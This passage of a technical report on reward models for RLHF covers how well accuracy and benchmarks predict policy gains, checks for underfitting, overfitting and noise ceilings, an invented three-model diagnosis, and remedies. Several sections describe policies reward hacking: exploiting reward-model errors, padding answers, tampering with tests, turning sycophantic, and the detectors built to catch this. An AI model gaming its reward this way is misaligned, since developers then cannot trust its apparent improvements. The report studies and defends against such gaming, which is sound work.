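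Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning one can help with the other, and the delay may disappear.

The effect also appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen language model trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once: start with a verb, and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each instruction earned half a point, the policy could learn the easier one and stall. When only responses that followed both instructions earned a reward, the policy learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding reward from mediocre responses can therefore prevent a stall, but it can also leave the policy without any rewarded responses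 to learn from.

### A measure that ignores some errors

The analysis suggests a test that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if

$$r_{\text{rejected}} < \max\{\,r_{\text{preferred}},\; \bar V\,\}$$

where $\bar V$ is the reward model's average score for the current policy's responses to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4, and the policy's own responses 1.0 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would move the policy away from both responses. The measure is always at least as high as ordinary accuracy, and it depends on the policy.

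To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models, using a policy-gradient method called RLOO on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM again served as the gold reward, and they averaged the gains over three runs. They measured each reward model's accuracy separately on 500 of the training prompts and on RewardBench 2, using ArmoRM's labels for both. *Regret* is the percentage of the largest gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

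The next table gives rank correlations with the gain in gold reward, followed by the regret. Both are recalculated from the paper's rounded results for each reward model.

| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.13 / 26% | 0.29 / 0% | −0.24 / 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.12 / 18% | 0.4 / 0% | −0.40 / 24% |
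| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.21 / 16% | −0.19 / 22% | −0.89 / 25% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.34 / 3% | 0.34 / 3% | 0.18 / 6% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy for both Llama policies. The two measures were almost identical for Qwen, presumably because this policy had no instruction tuning and its own responses scored so low that few errors fell below their average score. The correlation stayed negative for OLMo, and the regret rose. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely responses did not consistently help either.

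The evidence for the new measure is weak. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be larger than about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the correlations on the training prompts is that large. The zero regret for the two Llama policies also comes from a single reward model, which had the highest harm-aware accuracy for both. That model also ranked highest on this measure for OLMo, where it lost 22% of the possible gain. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can still be weak or negative, and that reliable evaluation may require more than adjusting ranking accuracy.

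The same reward model can improve one policy and damage another. A small InternLM2 model had an accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts, sixth among the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain of any of them for OLMo (0.28), but it lowered the gold reward of the smaller Llama policy by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the resulting Llama policy's answers to the original's only 0.9% of the time, so the collapse was not an artefact of the gold model. A developer could not have predicted it from the reward model's accuracy on these prompts.

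How well accuracy predicts gains also depends heavily on the choice of gold reward. The researchers repeated the test on the smaller Llama policy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as the gold model. The correlations calculated from their results are 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, much higher than with ArmoRM. The five reward models with the largest gains all belonged to the same Skywork family as the gold model, and they probably share much of its training data. Accuracy may predict gains well when it identifies reward models that resemble the gold reward in most respects. A reward model trained on human comparisons may lack this resemblance to the preferences it is meant to capture.

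### What benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks predict best-of-n results much better than reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction with RewardBench 2, where reward models must pick the one correct response out of four on most of the 1,865 prompts. For best-of-n, they used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Scores on the factuality section predicted results best overall, and scores on the maths section were especially good at predicting maths and coding results.

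The researchers then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well, roughly matching the one trained with direct preference optimisation, as long as the reward model suited the policy. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have made the reward models look more alike by leaving out any later decline from overoptimisation.

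Results were much worse when the reward model started from a different language model than the policy did, or was trained on a different kind of prompt. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models improved the policy little or not at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. Results from Shang and colleagues suggest that a shared starting model is not always necessary. For their Qwen policy, the best reward model was based on Llama, and the four based on Qwen did about as well as most of the others.

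*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a benchmark intended to reflect more closely what happens during training. One part contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same language model. Reward models have to find the correct responses among many similar ones, and their errors are ones a real policy would encounter. The best reward model averaged 69% accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, while a baseline that looked only at length averaged 46%.

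The benchmark also tracks how often the top-scoring response is correct as the number of samples rises from 1 to 32. On a set of coding problems, this rate fell for many reward models as the number of samples grew, a decline that a single accuracy figure would not reveal. Frick and colleagues also report that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks, like their own, predicted best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

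Accuracy on comparisons predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning because best-of-n closely resembles the accuracy test. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model orders a few responses from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores and on which responses the policy tends to produce, and it can move the policy to responses unlike any in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues also found best-of-n easier to predict, but by a smaller margin.

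The most recent of these tests, with 13 reward models, gives the least support to choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain for three of the four policies. For OLMo the correlation was −0.89, so choosing the least accurate reward models would have worked better. That result may be specific to OLMo or to ArmoRM as the gold reward, but it shows that a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better policy.

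### What accuracy is good for

Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model if the test comparisons resemble those that matter in training. Training against a reward model that is close to chance on such comparisons improves the policy little. Gao and colleagues found this with very small datasets, and the weakest reward models in the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2 also gave worse results.

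A low score on a general benchmark is weaker evidence. Two of the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues tested scored below 40 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25. One was the InternLM2 model, which ruined two of the four policies. The other, a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma, produced the second-largest gain for two policies and the third-largest for another. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 78%, so it was much better at this task than its benchmark score suggested. Rejecting both models would have avoided the worst failures but also discarded a useful reward model.

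High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy, and small differences in accuracy between accurate reward models are a poor basis for choosing one for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, a benchmark that covers the same skills as the intended task is a reasonable way to rank reward models. For reinforcement learning, a developer can use accuracy to discard weak candidates, then briefly train the policy with each remaining one and have people or an independent judge compare the results. However, the reward model that improves the policy fastest in a short run may not produce the best policy in the end.

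## Which checks detect underfitting and overfitting?

A reward model with a held-out accuracy of 70% may be underfitting or overfitting, or it may have reached the noise ceiling. Developers can usually distinguish these cases with a series of checks that take fairly little compute, but not with any single number. They can run most of the checks before training a policy. Overoptimisation doesn't appear until the policy changes, so developers have to check for it during policy training.

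### Splitting the data by prompt and by annotator

Checks on held-out comparisons are reliable only if those comparisons are separate from the training data, and a random split of pairs often does not keep them separate. Suppose a developer breaks each ranking of nine responses into 36 comparisons and holds out a random 10% of them. The reward model has then almost certainly trained on both responses in each held-out pair, because each response also appears in seven other comparisons. If an annotator misread a good response and ranked it last, the held-out comparisons that include it repeat the mistake, and the predictions of a model that memorised the mistake are counted as correct.

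Conversations can leak labels more directly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, crowdworkers chose which of two responses would continue a conversation, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The prompt of the second comparison therefore contains the winner of the first. If a random split puts the first comparison in the test set and the second in the training set, the model has already trained on text that includes the winning response.

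Assigning whole prompts, and whole conversations, to one side of the split reduces leakage. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) did this in *RH-Detect* for a collection of public datasets by grouping records with identical prompts. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so some leakage can remain. A developer can measure the leakage by training once with each kind of split. If accuracy is 75% with a random split and 70% with a split by prompt, about five percentage points came from familiar text.

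Holding out all the labels from some annotators also tests whether the model has learned the tastes of particular people. This matters most when a few people supply most of the labels. Bai and colleagues found at one stage that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of their data, so a random test set would mostly contain labels from people the model had already learned from. A drop in accuracy on new annotators may also reflect real differences in preference, as it may for the labellers Ouyang and colleagues held out.

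### Training and validation curves

The next check is to plot log loss and accuracy on the training and held-out comparisons throughout training. If the training and held-out curves level off together, the model is underfitting or has reached the noise ceiling. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting.

Accuracy and log loss are both needed because log loss can worsen while accuracy holds. Dividing all scores by one constant shows whether the score gaps are merely too wide or the ranking has become worse. The developer chooses the constant that minimises log loss on half of the held-out pairs, then measures log loss on the other half. The earlier example model, with 95% training accuracy, 75% held-out accuracy and a margin of 2.94, has a held-out log loss of 0.79. Dividing its scores by 2.7 reduces the margin to 1.1 and the loss to 0.56, the lowest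 possible at that accuracy when all margins are equal. If the rescaled loss is still well above the lowest held-out loss from earlier in training, the model has also become worse at ranking responses or at assigning large gaps to the right pairs.

The held-out result at the best checkpoint slightly overstates the reward model's performance, because the developer picked that checkpoint for its result on the same pairs. The final figure should come from pairs that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

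### Estimating the noise ceiling

Curves that level off at 70% mean little until the developer knows how high they could have gone. Repeated labels for the same pairs give an estimate. If two annotators agree on a share A of pairs, and their labels are independent draws from the same population, the accuracy ceiling lies between these limits:

$$A \;\leq\; \text{ceiling} \;\leq\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

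To derive this, let d be the majority's lead on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2, and agreement is (1 + the average of d²)/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, the average of d is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of the average of d².

These limits can be far apart. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, which they note nearly matches the 66.9% agreement between labellers. But 66.9% agreement between labellers is compatible with a ceiling of up to 79%, so the model could have been more than 12 points below that ceiling.

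More labels per pair narrow the range. With four labels, a developer can check how often the majority of three matches the fourth. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their majority would match the fourth label 78.8% of the time if every pair were equally hard, but only 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. About 500 pairs are enough to distinguish these extremes, because the standard error is then at most about 2 points.

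Small samples make estimates of annotator agreement unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2) and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reward model and the annotators should also be compared on the same pairs. Bai and colleagues measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, and their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on those than on the full test set.

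Comparing training accuracy with the ceiling directly tests for memorisation. A model that had learned only the true preferences would score near the ceiling on its training labels. If the ceiling is 78% and training accuracy is 97%, the model must have fitted most of the labels that went against the majority.

### Calibration at each score gap

To check calibration, a developer groups held-out pairs by the gap between their two scores and measures how often annotators preferred the higher-scoring response in each group. These frequencies should follow the logistic curve. Frequencies below the curve mean that the gaps are too wide, which happens when the model memorises its training pairs. Frequencies above it mean that the gaps are too narrow, which can happen when regularisation is too strong.

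Bai and colleagues drew this plot for their reward models. Those trained only on comparisons about helpfulness followed the curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. They held out 35% of the data for this analysis, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. Large score gaps between responses are rare in most datasets, but optimising a policy against the reward model will push towards them.

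A reward model can be well calibrated even if it has learned very little. If longer answers win 60% of comparisons, a model that always scores the longer answer 0.4 higher is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about answers except the effect of their length. Good overall calibration can also hide errors among the best responses. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

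A reward model can be calibrated on the tested pairs but still overstate a policy's total improvement, which builds up from many small gains during training. Suppose the model scores response A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, and both gaps are calibrated. The 4-point gap between A and C then implies that people prefer A 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true figure to be lower, because human preferences may not add up along a single scale.

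The choice of test pairs also affects measured accuracy. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference. This removed many near-ties, so accuracy on the remaining pairs is probably higher than it would be on the full set.

### Memorising a few hundred pairs

A model that seems to underfit may have a fault in its training code. A quick test is to train a copy on about 300 comparisons for many epochs. Any large network with trainable weights should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them, with a log loss close to zero. If it doesn't, possible causes include a learning rate that is too low, too many frozen weights, or a bug that cuts off the end of long responses, leaving the two texts in a pair identical. This test could have helped to explain why score gaps stayed near zero on most training pairs for the reward models of Singhal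 and colleagues, who apparently trained only small adapters.

The sample should not contain the same pair with opposite labels. No model can fit both labels, so the average log loss on those two comparisons can't fall below 0.693.

Passing the test rules out only gross faults. A model with enough capacity to memorise 300 pairs may still lack the capacity to learn subtle judgements about mathematics. The test also doesn't show whether a single score can express the preferences, because the data can't contain a cycle of preferences when each response appears in only one pair.

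Training the reward model again on random labels gives a rough idea of how easily it memorises noise. If it needs only slightly more epochs to fit random labels than real ones, it is probably fitting the real ones mostly by memorising them too.

### Learning curves over data and model size

If the model works but remains below the ceiling, training it on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons shows how much it might gain from more data. Training models of several sizes shows whether capacity is the problem. If neither more data nor a larger model still improves performance, the likely causes are label noise, missing information about the annotators, or preferences that one score can't express.

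Bai and colleagues trained for one epoch at a constant learning rate, so a single run showed approximately how performance changed with dataset size. This is less reliable if the learning rate declines during training, because the model halfway through such a run differs from one from a completed run on half the data.

The curves need a large test set because the expected gains are small. Doubling the data adds about 1 point of accuracy, by Bai and colleagues' formula. With 7,000 test pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy measurement is 0.5 points, so the gain from one doubling is hard to distinguish from noise. The gain from several doublings is much easier to detect, and testing every model on the same pairs also helps. Each kind of prompt should also have its own curve, because Bai and colleagues found more regular trends for helpfulness and harmlessness alone than for the mixture.

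### Comparison with length alone

A reward model's accuracy should be compared with that of a rule that always picks the longer response. If the rule gets 62% and the model 65%, the model may have learned little more than to prefer longer responses. A model that relies on length can have the same overall accuracy as one that judges quality poorly, so accuracy should also be measured separately on pairs where annotators preferred the shorter response. A model that relies on length does far worse than chance on these pairs.

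Developers should repeat the comparison as the policy improves, because simple measures can become worse at predicting labellers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, which counts word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from policies trained only on written examples, but about 50% of the time on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. On that policy's summaries, their reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

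Length can also be a legitimate part of quality, so a strong correlation between reward and length warrants a closer look but does not prove that the reward model is at fault. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, their best policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length therefore accounted for some of the policy's wins, but not most of them.

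### Disagreement on the policy's own responses

The last checks before policy training use responses from the policy instead of the dataset. In one check, the developer trains two or more reward models with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. Each model scores several of the policy's responses to each prompt. The developer subtracts each model's average score for that prompt, because only differences within a prompt matter, and then compares the results across models. If the models agree on held-out pairs but disagree on the policy's responses, the training comparisons don't determine how to score those responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles of reward models as a common way to estimate this uncertainty.

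Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the models may share the same error. For example, suppose we add a second reward model to the earlier example of best-of-1,000 sampling, in which the true rewards and the reward model's errors both had a variance of 1. The second model's errors have the same variance, and are partly shared with the first model and partly independent. The policy picks the response that one of the two models scores highest.

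| Share of error variance common to both models | Accuracy of each model on noise-free pairs | Correlation between their scores | Score from the model used for selection | Score from the other model | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Half | 75% | 0.75 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| All | 75% | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The harm to the policy is the same in every row, but comparing the two models reveals all, half or none of it, depending on the row. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is a weak test for overfitting, because both train on the same wrong labels and may memorise them in the same way. Comparing models trained on different data is more informative.

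The scores of the same responses can also be used to calculate reward variance, which Razin and colleagues used to predict how fast a policy learns. If the scores hardly vary, people can compare some of the responses. If they have clear preferences, the reward model is missing something. Otherwise, the policy may have little left to learn on those prompts.

Developers can also look at how the reward model scores the policy's failures. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with learned reward models that judge camera images. The reward models could tell success from failure, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. Most of the untrained policy's failures made little progress and scored low, but handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher than competing attempts. Because this pattern appeared before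 training, the researchers could use the untrained policy's attempts to predict where training would make the problem worse. For a language model, the equivalent check is to collect bad answers from the starting policy and see whether any score above its ordinary answers.

Checks run before training can't show when exploits will come to dominate, so the policy still needs monitoring during training even if the results are good. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that exploited its reward more often before training could take much longer to reach that point than one that exploited it less often. The timing also differed substantially when the same starting policy was trained with different settings. These findings are compatible with those of *CriticHack*, which examines how the reward ranks particular failures rather than how common exploits are at the start.

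### The split-half test

Once policy training begins, the proxy reward will rise whether or not the responses improve, so the developer needs another scorer for comparison. To get one, Bai and colleagues split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one, the *train* model, and used the other, the *test* model, only to score the policy's responses.

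They ran this experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the train model always had 52 billion parameters, and in the other it was the same size as the policy. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy. Because the zero point of each reward model is arbitrary, they first subtracted the model's average score on several thousand held-out samples from its scores.

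With the largest models, the train and test scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the train score was higher. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

Bai and colleagues describe the gap as overfitting to the train model. In this report's terms, the policy has overoptimised, because it exploits errors in the train model that the test model doesn't share. Some of those errors may come from memorised labels and others from too few comparisons of a certain kind of response. Telling these causes apart requires the held-out curves.

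The researchers call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same ways. If annotators in both halves favoured long answers, both models will reward length, and their scores will rise together while the policy pads its answers. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but there may be a problem even without one. The gap also gives only a minimum for the damage. In the middle row of the table above, the test model rates the selected response at 3.4, below the train model's 4.6 but well above the true reward of 2.3.

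The test lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, according to Bai and colleagues' formula, because each model is trained on only half of the data. To avoid this loss, a developer can run the test once to choose the training length, then train the final reward model on all the data. That model should be somewhat more robust than either model trained on half, but its limit is not guaranteed to be the same.

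A scorer from another organisation, built on different data and a different language model, is likely to share fewer errors with the proxy. But it may measure slightly different preferences, so the two may disagree even where the proxy is correct.

### Human preference as the policy moves away

Only people can detect errors that all the reward models share. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that the policies ended up at different distances from the starting policy. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries. The researchers plotted how the share of comparisons that a policy won, and the share that the reward model predicted, varied with the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy.

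Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their actual preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. The plot used an early version of the reward model, so the location of its peak is weak evidence of where the peak would be for later versions. Each point is a separate training run with its own penalty, rather than a stage of one run.

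Measuring each policy's win rate is the most trustworthy check for overoptimisation, and also the most expensive. With 400 comparisons per policy, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop but not a slight decline. Distinguishing a win rate of 60% from one of 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 comparisons per policy.

Bai and colleagues found that a gap between predicted and actual preferences doesn't always come from the reward model. They converted reward scores to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, at about 174 Elo points per point of reward. Crowdworkers then talked to different snapshots of a policy and chose between their responses. The policy improved greatly during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

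To find out why the reward model's predictions differed from people's choices, the researchers calculated the ratings in several ways. The original prediction used single responses to held-out prompts, while the crowdworkers' choices came from whole conversations with the tested models. When the reward model scored those same conversations, its predictions moved much closer to people's choices. Using only the order of its scores, rather than their size, made little further difference. A significant part of the gap came from testing the reward model on different text from what people had judged, so developers should have both judge the same text when comparing them.

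Win rates can also miss changes in style that annoy people over time. Lambert warns that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when there is no measurable exploitation of the reward. Reading a random sample of responses at each checkpoint is an easy way to notice these changes.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Human labels on the policy's new responses also directly measure the reward model's accuracy on the outputs it now scores. If accuracy was 75% on the original held-out pairs and is 60% on fresh pairs, the reward model has probably become less reliable as the policy changed.

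*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* used a simulation in which a gold model judged responses in place of people. The researchers collected responses from three PPO runs and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. They then separated the PPO responses that the starting policy could plausibly have produced from those it could not.

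| PPO run | Proxy's accuracy, plausible responses | Proxy's accuracy, implausible responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The reward model was about as accurate on the plausible responses as on the ordinary test set. It had become worse only on text unlike its training data.

How the developer forms the pairs affects what the result means. Late in policy training, the reward model will score nearly every response from the current policy above the starting policy's. Its accuracy on pairs with one response from each policy is then almost the same as the current policy's win rate, so an accuracy of 55% means that people barely prefer the current policy. Pairs in which both responses come from the current policy test whether the reward model can still guide improvement.

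A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new pairs are harder. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all their helpfulness and harmlessness data. It was right on 74% of test pairs from their original policy, 70% of those chosen with the help of a reward model, and 67% of those from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The model had trained on all three kinds of pair, and Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Having several people label a small sample of the new pairs would show how far the noise ceiling had fallen.

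### Automatic detectors and their hit rates

Human checks are too slow to run at every step, so researchers have built automatic alarms. They evaluate these by *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real cases that trigger an alarm.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a training run when its score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row. This rule caught 99.3% of the bad runs, with a precision of 98.3%, and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the bad runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

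However, the curves came from a simulator rather than real training runs. It made 60% of RLHF runs peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, while the rest kept rising apart from noise, so a rule that looks for declines was almost bound to do well. The results still help with choosing how many falls to wait for before stopping. Stopping after one was too sensitive to noise, and waiting for four almost never triggered a stop, because evaluations came only after every 15% of training and few remained after the peak. With a real policy, the rule can only be as good as the evaluation it uses, which must not share the reward model's errors.

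*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that a combination of six detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The episodes came from video games, simulated robots and similar tasks, and two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward. A developer training a language model on human preferences has no true reward, so these rates probably don't apply there.

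Language models can also look for exploits in a policy's output. Quan and colleagues had six models rate how likely each of 5,021 transcripts was to show reward hacking, defined broadly as satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. The best detector ranked a random hacked transcript above a random clean one about 96% of the time. At a fixed threshold, individual detectors flagged from 2.2% to 35.3% of clean transcripts. Among the detectors that covered all the data, the four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on long transcripts involving tools than on the others.

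Many of those transcripts show tricks, such as tampering with a test program, that don't apply to a reward model trained on comparisons. The closest category is padding an answer to impress the evaluator, on which the two best detectors were about 95% accurate. Even good detectors produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. If 1% of a policy's responses are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2.2% of the clean responses, only 29% of its alarms are correct. A rise in the number of alarms during training is therefore more informative than any single alarm.

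Some detectors use a model's internal representations instead of its text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, discarding whatever doesn't help predict preferences. The researchers measure how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses in this representation, and report the share that lies improbably far away. This share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply at about the time exploits appeared. The main evidence is a set of plots, with exploits identified by GPT-4, rather than a measured hit rate. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not a reliable sign of exploits, so a developer would have to train this kind of model to use the method.

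*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside a policy that had learned to apologise because its reward model overvalued apologies. The policy's internal states differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, but sixteen examples are far too few to estimate how often a detector based on this difference would be right.

### Diagnosing three reward models

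In this invented case, a developer has trained three reward models on the same comparisons, and the policy trained against each one is disappointing. The developer estimates the noise ceiling at 78% from repeated labels. Annotators preferred the longer response in 62% of pairs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 65% | 97% | 77% |
| Held-out accuracy | 65% | 70% | 76% |
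| Held-out log loss | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Held-out log loss after rescaling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Held-out accuracy where annotators preferred the shorter response | 24% | 63% | 71% |
| Correlation between two seeds on the policy's responses | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Rise in proxy reward at a KL divergence of 20 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Win rate against the starting policy, KL divergence of 5 | 52% | 56% | 66% |
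| Win rate against the starting policy, KL divergence of 20 | 51% | 44% | 45% |

Model A is underfitted. Its training and held-out accuracies are equal, but both are 13 points below the ceiling and only 3 points above the length rule. It is wrong 76% of the time when annotators preferred the shorter response. The models trained from the two seeds agree because they have learned the same shortcut. The developer confirms that the model can memorise 300 pairs, which makes a bug unlikely. Doubling the data doesn't help, but a much larger model trained on the same comparisons reaches 74%, so the original was too small.

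Model B is overfitted. Its training accuracy is 19 points above the ceiling, so it has memorised most of the labels that went against the majority. Rescaling removes much of the excess log loss, but a checkpoint saved after the first epoch had a loss of 0.54 and an accuracy of 74%. Later training therefore worsened the ranking as well as widening the reward gaps. The two seeds also produce conflicting scores for the policy's responses, although this alone wouldn't prove that memorised labels were the cause.

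Model C has learned the comparisons well, but the policy has overoptimised it. The model's accuracy is close to the ceiling, rescaling makes no difference, and the policy improved at first. The win rate then fell from 66% to 45% while the proxy reward kept rising. Held-out accuracy can't be used to detect this decline, so the developer collects new pairs in which both responses come from the final policy. Model C is right on only 57% of these, well below the 75% ceiling estimated from repeated labels.

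Policies B and C have almost the same final win rate, so a developer who looked only at the policies could not have told the two problems apart. For each symptom, the table below lists the test that best separates the likely explanations.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out accuracy level off together at a low value | Underfitting, or noisy labels | Collect repeated labels for the same pairs and estimate the ceiling |
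| Accuracy is below the ceiling on training and held-out pairs alike | Model too small, too little data or training, or preferences that one score can't express | Vary model size, data and training length one at a time |
| The model can't memorise 300 pairs | Bug, frozen weights or a learning rate that is too low | Check the inputs, then unfreeze the weights or raise the learning rate and repeat |
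| Training accuracy is well above the noise ceiling | Memorised labels | Compare held-out results with those of an earlier checkpoint |
| Held-out log loss rises but accuracy doesn't fall | Score gaps that are too wide | Rescale all scores by one constant and measure the loss again |
| Accuracy drops when the split is by prompt | Related text on both sides of the old split | Group all comparisons that share a prompt, response or conversation |
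| Accuracy is far below chance when annotators preferred the shorter response | Reliance on length | Test on pairs of equal length |
| Proxy reward hardly rises during policy training | Missing distinctions, or responses that are equally good | Ask people to compare the policy's own responses |
| Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data diverge as the policy changes | Overoptimisation of errors that they don't share | Have people compare the policy before and after the divergence |
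| Both of those models' scores rise but people like the responses less | Overoptimisation of an error that they share | Read the highest-scoring responses and test the suspected feature in isolation |
| Held-out accuracy is good but the policy gets worse as proxy reward rises | Overoptimisation of a reward model that fits its data well | Label fresh pairs from the current policy, some of them repeatedly |

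## Which remedy fits which failure?

Models A, B and C each need a different remedy. Shorter training would help Model B, which memorised its labels, but would worsen Model A's underfitting. Neither shorter training nor a larger network would help Model C much, because the comparisons it was trained on no longer resemble the policy's responses.

| Remedy | Failure it suits | Main cost | Effect on an underfitted reward model |
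|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Memorised labels | Almost none | Harmful |
| Iterative data smoothing | Memorised labels | Several epochs instead of one | Harmful if labels soften too fast |
| Flipping or smoothing doubtful labels | Memorised labels | Several extra reward models | Can erase preferences it hasn't learned |
| Text-generation loss on hidden states | Few comparisons, unfamiliar text | A little more computation per step | No harm in the main tests |
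| Ensemble with conservative scoring | Errors that the models don't share | Several reward models to train and run | Helps little if all members miss the same distinction |
| Retraining on the new policy's responses | Overoptimisation caused by distribution shift | New labels and repeated policy training | Helps if the new pairs cover what was missing |
| Larger model or more varied comparisons | Underfitting | Computation or labels | Helpful |
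| Richer preference model | Preferences that one score can't express | More complicated policy training | Helpful |

### Stopping earlier and rescaling

Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and held-out comparisons. For Model B, it means going back to the checkpoint from the first epoch. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss, so the choice of when to stop is often the only protection against memorisation. (Grouping all the comparisons from one ranking into a batch, as the InstructGPT team did, is just as cheap.)

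If the score gaps are too wide but the ranking is still good, dividing all scores by one constant is enough.

### Softening the labels during training

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, lets training continue for many epochs by changing the labels as well as the model. Each comparison starts with a label y of 1, meaning that the annotator's choice is certainly right. Every epoch then applies two updates:

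$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta, y) \qquad\qquad y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

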